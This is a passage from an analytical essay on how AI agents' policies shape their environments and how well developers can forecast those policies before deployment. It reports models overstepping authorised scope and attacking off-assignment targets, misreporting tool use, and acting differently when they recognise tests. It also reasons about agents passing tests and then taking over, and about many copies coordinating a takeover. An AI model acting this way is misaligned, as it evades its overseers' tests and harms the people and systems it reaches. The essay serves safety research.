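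The conditions for policy-dependence seem to be common. Hillenbrand and colleagues cite a 2017 European Commission report, according to which most online firms tracked their competitors' prices and two thirds of those used pricing software, so more than a third of online firms used it nearly a decade ago. But a firm's software can react to prices even if no rival reasons about that software.

Hillenbrand and colleagues studied how people choose such rules when they can't revise them during play. They had 966 participants design pricing rules, which then competed for fifty periods. Each pair played five rounds and could redesign their rules between rounds, after seeing the price history. During a round, each rule reacted only to current prices and to who had made the last sale, so forecasts could matter only when participants chose their rules.

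Prices were highest when participants could press a single button to set up a price-matching rule that started at 10, and a message said that both sellers would profit from it. The message may also have helped each participant predict what the other would do. Advice from a neutral chatbot didn't raise prices significantly. When Hillenbrand and colleagues let language models design the rules, reasoning models reached substantially higher prices than people, mostly by choosing tit-for-tat rules. Models without reasoning reached low prices.

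A firm can also commit to a learning algorithm instead of a fixed rule. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that treats deploying a learning algorithm as the first move in a leader-follower game. If the leader uses any no-regret algorithm, one that in the long run does about as well as the best fixed price, and the follower more or less optimises against it, prices end up above the competitive level.

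In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026), firms choose how fast their algorithms learn, given the competitor's algorithm. If a firm gains more by undercutting a high-priced rival than a low-priced one, faster learning is always better and the game has no equilibrium. If it gains less, there can be an equilibrium in which firms choose an intermediate speed. A firm's profits then depend on how its algorithm would change over time as well as on the prices it sets today.

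### Release and access decisions

The developer often decides whether to release the most capable AI models. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision depended on the model's disposition and not just its abilities, because a model that oversteps its authority may be fully able to respect it.

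Earlier that month, OpenAI had said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). Like the gatekeeper who scans for tools, OpenAI based its decision on how much damage someone could do with the model, regardless of how the model tended to behave.

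The two kinds of decision partly overlap. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. To the extent that these refusals come from the model itself and not from filters around it, the decision to release it publicly also relied on a forecast of how it would behave. A developer could release a model that was incapable of attacking anything without knowing whether it would try, but release decisions depend more on such forecasts as models become more capable.

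Even a decision about a model's disposition depends on the model's policy only if the tests reveal that disposition. If they reveal only how the model behaves when tested, a state that records the test results is enough to describe the situation.

Is non-release a payoff to the model at all? It clearly is to OpenAI, which loses the revenue. For the model, it depends on what goals the model has, if it has any:

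- If the model wants something in the outside world that only released copies could bring about, being shelved is like ending up at O.
- If it wants only to complete the task in front of it, the decision comes too late to matter. Rewards after the end of the task have no weight, so the prospect of release gives the model no reason to behave well in a test.
- If it wants something in the world but doesn't care who brings it about, the cost depends on its replacement. A successor with the same goal would make being shelved nearly harmless, while a successor with a different goal would not.

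The long-run theorems of Turner and colleagues assume far-sighted goals. Anyone who uses them to argue that a model will avoid shutdown should therefore also accept that being shelved instead of released could hinder the same model's goals.

A model that cares only about its current task may still resist an operator who tries to switch it off halfway through, since it can't finish the task if it is off. The threat of non-release wouldn't deter it, because it doesn't care what happens after the task. For such a model, release decisions work only by selection, keeping some policies out of use without giving the model an incentive to have a different policy.

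### Copies that share a policy

When many copies of one model work in the same place, their policy affects their payoffs even if no one predicts that policy. Each copy's environment includes the other copies, so changing their shared policy changes every copy's environment.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Newcomb-like problems as cases in which the world contains several approximate copies of the agent. It discusses the idea that an agent should treat its exact copies as fully under its control, in the sense that they will reach whatever decision it reaches.

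Suppose that $N$ copies share a server. A copy gains 1 by sending too many requests, but doing so costs every copy, including itself, an amount $c$. If each copy does this with probability $q$, the average payoff per copy is

$$q\,(1 - cN)$$

A single copy gains $1 - c$ by sending too many requests, whatever the others do. But if $N$ is greater than $1/c$, the best policy is for no copy to do it. With $c = 0.05$, this is true when there are more than twenty copies.

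The numbers can be far larger than that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files during the evaluation that led to the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). With that many copies on one server, restraint would be the better policy even if $c$ were only a thousandth of what a copy gains. (The incident shows only how many agents can share an environment. It doesn't show that a shared policy caused the attack.)

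Learning the value of actions won't necessarily lead copies to the best policy. Bell and colleagues point out that when an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium when both players use them. In the server example, a learner that can settle only on a ratifiable policy would have to settle on sending too many requests, as selfish strangers would.

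Copies can also make more outcomes possible. Suppose taking over a system requires 600 copies to act at once. A single copy that tries achieves nothing, but a policy of trying succeeds if there are 1,200 copies and enough of them are in a position to act. Takeover is then one of the options that a policy can bring about. Here the dependence on policy adds such options, whereas a forecasting gatekeeper removes them, so it can strengthen the tendency that the power-seeking theorems describe.

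Two copies with the same policy won't always take the same action. They may have different instructions or have seen different files, which puts them in different states. If they coordinate by exchanging messages, each one responds partly to ordinary actions by another copy.

### Routine work

Most coding and data work seems to involve no policy-dependence. A compiler accepts or rejects a file based on what the file contains. The result for the same file would not change if the agent behaved differently in another project, or if it had been more or less likely to write that version. The same is true of a database query, a unit test or a script that removes duplicate rows from a spreadsheet.

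People who work with an agent may still form expectations about it. A reviewer who has seen fifty good changes from an agent may only skim the fifty-first, but she is reacting to its record, which a model of the environment can include in the state. But if a manager lets a new agent run commands without approval because she has read that its underlying AI model is trustworthy, she is acting on a forecast. Such decisions tend to come before the work starts, and a long series of ordinary steps follows.

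Within that series, the original theorems apply unchanged if their other conditions hold. Suppose a script stops every job after an hour. Whether the job stops depends on the clock, not on what the agent would do with more time. If the agent has a goal it could still advance after the hour, the theorems about shutdown apply to it as they would in any other MDP.

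## How accurately an AI system's policy can be predicted

A gatekeeper can restrain an agent only to the extent that she can predict its policy. If she is only guessing, few agents will be deterred from trying to take over when they would lose only a little by being refused. To predict what a real AI system will do, she could look at its behaviour in the past and in tests, what it writes about its own reasoning, and what happens inside its network.

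### Past behaviour

An agent's past behavior supports a forecast if its policy hasn't changed and the new situation resembles the old ones. A new model has no record of behavior in use, so forecasters have to start from the records of other models.

Other models' behavior can help predict how a given model will act. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran twelve models through nine evaluations and measured, for example, how often each model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. They compared ways of predicting these rates, scoring each method by the correlation between its predictions and the actual rates. When another model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted the rates from the target model's record in other conditions, it scored 0.28. Averaging the other models' rates in the same condition scored 0.53, without using any information about the target.

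But this average was much less useful for some kinds of behaviour than for others. It scored 0.89 for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, but −0.09 and 0.38 on two evaluations of whether agents break their rules. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliable variation in rule-breaking is specific to the model, compared with about 4% of the variation in which subjects a model finds hard. Other models' records seem to help least in predicting what an agent does when it acts on its own, which is the behaviour a gatekeeper cares about most.

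A model's immediate predecessor may be a better guide. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases. For GPT-5.4, it was hard to make better predictions than by assuming each kind would be as common as with the previous model, because many rates barely changed. However, rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation, so a record of a model's behaviour can go out of date even while the model stays the same.

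A record of past behavior also covers only situations the agent has been in, so if the agent has never been inside the building, the record doesn't show what it would do there.

### Behaviour in tests

Tests can put a model in situations that haven't come up in use. Testers usually write difficult prompts, or collect real ones that made earlier models misbehave, and count the failures. This finds weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the model will fail in use.

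Williams and colleagues instead took ordinary conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model counted the replies that fell into each category of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same count on real conversations to check the forecast. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the outcome.

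When a kind of misbehaviour became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time.

Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and the previous model's rates already show which. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, though it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it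 had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

The graders were also GPT-5 models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post about another developer's model, warns that when a developer's evaluators come from the same family as the model they judge, agreement between them may only reflect shared assumptions.

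OpenAI has since used simulation on coding agents. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. They flagged actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

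Developers can watch a model start the same task thousands of times, then change one detail and run it again, which no employer could do with a job candidate. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Such experiments can reveal far more about an agent's policy than a gatekeeper could learn about a human visitor. They also show that a forecast can depend heavily on a detail of the situation.

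### Models that recognise tests

Running a test more often doesn't help if the model can tell that it is a test and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

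Some tests are much easier to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Simulated deployments were much harder to distinguish from real traffic, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic on this and two other measures of test awareness.

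These results show that models can recognise tests when asked. Models also mention being tested, unprompted, in their written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the rate of such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

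Apollo's figures for GPT-6 Astra are also high. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the first setting. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

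Astra also mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned it, Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model can notice a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic reports that the test awareness of its Claude Mythos 5 is "not always verbalized".

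A model's recognising a test doesn't always make the test invalid. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If an odd task would make the model equally suspicious in real use, and such tasks are as common in real use as in the test, the test still represents real use. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it expects its actions to have no consequences. UK AISI doesn't yet know how far this explains Astra's attacks in the simulated challenges.

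### Apparent and real restraint

Suppose an agent cooperates whenever it thinks it is being tested and takes over otherwise. If it recognises each test with probability $a$, independently of the others, it passes all $n$ tests with probability $a^n$. Its chance of passing 100 tests is about 0.003% when $a = 0.9$ and about 37% when $a = 0.99$.

It is generous to assume that the tests are independent. If they all have the same format and the agent recognises it, the agent passes a thousand tests as easily as one. A gatekeeper who relies on these tests will then wrongly admit such an agent every time, even if she is right about every agent that behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere.

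If T, C and O are worth 10, 5 and 0, an agent that cooperates everywhere earns 5, while one that cooperates only in tests still gets in and earns 10. The environment rewards good behaviour in tests but does not penalise what the agent would do elsewhere. As with the gatekeeper who checks records, the agent has a reason to pass the tests but no reason to cooperate afterwards.

More realistic tests can change this. An agent with these payoffs does better to cooperate whenever it thinks there is a more than 50% chance that a takeover would happen only in a test and lead to refusal. If it never has strong enough evidence that it isn't being tested, it will cooperate in the real building too, so the gatekeeper can rely on its restraint.

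But tests of the behaviour she cares about are hard to make realistic. Ordinary conversations make convincing tests, but they hardly ever include an opportunity to take over, and tests that create one tend to look artificial. In the alignment tests that Williams and colleagues used, GPT-5.2's written reasoning discussed how it was being overseen or graded in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real traffic.

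### Stated reasoning

A forecaster who suspects that a model is behaving well only for show could ask it what it would do, but its answers barely predict its behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar described a situation to a model and asked how often it would misbehave, its answers had a correlation of 0.04 with its behaviour. Showing it the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" instead gave 0.28. On harmful behaviours, models also gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models weren't detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones.

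The reasoning a model writes before it acts (its chain of thought) can be better evidence. If a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps, a plan to do something harmful may have to appear in the text. This evidence gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing anything. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) tested models without written reasoning on over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person just over three minutes, and this length has been doubling roughly every year. The paper's median forecast is more than seven minutes by 2028, with substantial uncertainty.

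GPT-6 Astra may be well ahead of this trend. OpenAI reports that Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models, and that it can do far more without one. UK AISI's results suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without a chain of thought may have increased about tenfold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because its tests suggested that Astra respects restrictions more reliably than Sol. But as written reasoning becomes less informative, that judgement relies more on tests, and Astra often recognises when it is being tested. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that the evidence from written reasoning would disappear entirely if models stopped using a chain of thought.

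Williams and colleagues give a rough indication of how much accuracy forecasters would lose if they couldn't read a model's reasoning. They repeated their simulation with public conversations, once with graders who could read the reasoning and once with graders who couldn't. For misaligned actions, such as deceiving a user about which tools the model had used, the average error was a factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, these kinds of misbehaviour are common in chats, and many of them are visible in the reply. Access to the reasoning should matter more when a harmful act looks like an honest mistake.

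Written reasoning also often comes too late to help a gatekeeper decide whether to let an agent in. If the agent first writes about taking over once it is inside, a monitor may still be able to stop it.

### Internal representations

Developers can also read the activity inside a model's network, which doesn't require the model to write anything. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input and predicts what the model will do. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes probes that use a model's internal state after it has read a prompt and before it answers. They identify, with high precision, cases in which the model will refuse, comply with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round its training) or ignore formatting instructions. They work less well for long answers, and an agent's work inside the building could involve hundreds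 of steps.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity, which is the most direct way to find out whether it behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal representations linked to test awareness. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, while other behaviours changed little. The model may therefore have shown some of its restraint only because it suspected a test. However, Anthropic points out that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and that it might do this in real use as well.

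Anthropic repeated the experiment with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the results, reports that suppression again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The limited effect on power-seeking is encouraging, since the theorems are about power-seeking, but how much it shows depends on how well the suppression worked. Mowshowitz notes that in Opus 4.6, the method reduced the model's remarks about being tested much more than it reduced the model's unspoken awareness of being tested.

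*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such experiments. A network may represent the difference between a test and real use without acting on it. Its behaviour may also change because of superficial formatting, without any internal representation that researchers could find and suppress. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes more generally that nobody yet has a reliable mapping between how a model represents its situation, what it says about it and what it does.

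Evidence from inside a model can still show things that its behaviour doesn't. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic says its analyses indicate that the model is aware, while acting, that these actions are transgressive. This helps distinguish recklessness from an honest mistake, but evidence about an action in progress doesn't predict the model's next action.

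### Average accuracy and the rare act

So far, the gatekeeper has had a single accuracy $p$ for every agent, but a real forecaster has at least two. Let $p_T$ be the chance that the gatekeeper correctly refuses an agent that would take over, and $p_C$ the chance that she correctly admits one that would cooperate. Only $p_T$ affects whether what an agent loses by being refused deters it from trying to take over.

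A gatekeeper can have high average accuracy and a very low $p_T$. If one agent in a thousand would take over, a gatekeeper who admits everyone is right 99.9% of the time, but her $p_T$ is 0 and she deters nobody.

Rare acts are also hard to find by sampling. If a model never does something in $n$ independent trials, we can rule out a rate above roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. OpenAI's coding simulation had a higher severity level for harmful actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and the grader flagged neither model at that level in 54,218 tasks. This is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 18,000, even if the grader missed nothing and the model behaved as it would in real use. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance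 of including it.

A developer who can run a model repeatedly can predict rare behaviours better than by counting how often they occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query in a small test produces a given behaviour, even if the behaviour never occurs. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so it can be extrapolated to a much larger set. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested, and the behaviours included power-seeking actions. But the method extrapolates only to more queries of the same kind, so it couldn't predict a takeover by an agent that waits for a situation unlike any of its tests.

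### Figures that could stand in for the gatekeeper's accuracy

Several of these measurements look as if they could supply a value for $p$, but none does so directly:

| Figure | What it measures | Why it isn't $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 92% (Williams and colleagues) | How often a simulation predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common | It is about changes in rates over many conversations, not whether a particular agent would take over |
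| 0.53 (Blandfort and Pawar) | Correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models | A correlation isn't a probability of being right, and this one was lower for rule-breaking by agents |
| 0.063% (OpenAI) | Share of simulated coding tasks in which Astra received a severe flag | It is a forecast of behaviour, not a measure of how often such forecasts are right |
| 0.89 (Li and colleagues) | How well the best model distinguished tests from real use | It is the agent's accuracy about the gatekeeper's tests, not her accuracy about the agent |

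The 92% figure is the closest to $p_T$, because it comes from comparing forecasts with what happened after release. Using it as $p_T$ would still require assuming that rare, deliberate acts are as easy to predict as changes in common misbehaviour.

To measure $p_T$ directly, researchers would need models whose dispositions they already knew. They could, for instance, train some models to take over in one particular kind of situation. Forecasters who hadn't seen that situation would predict what each model would do in it. The researchers would then run the models and score the predictions separately for the models trained to take over and for the rest. The result might not apply to models that acquired such a disposition by accident, since a deliberately trained disposition could be easier to detect.
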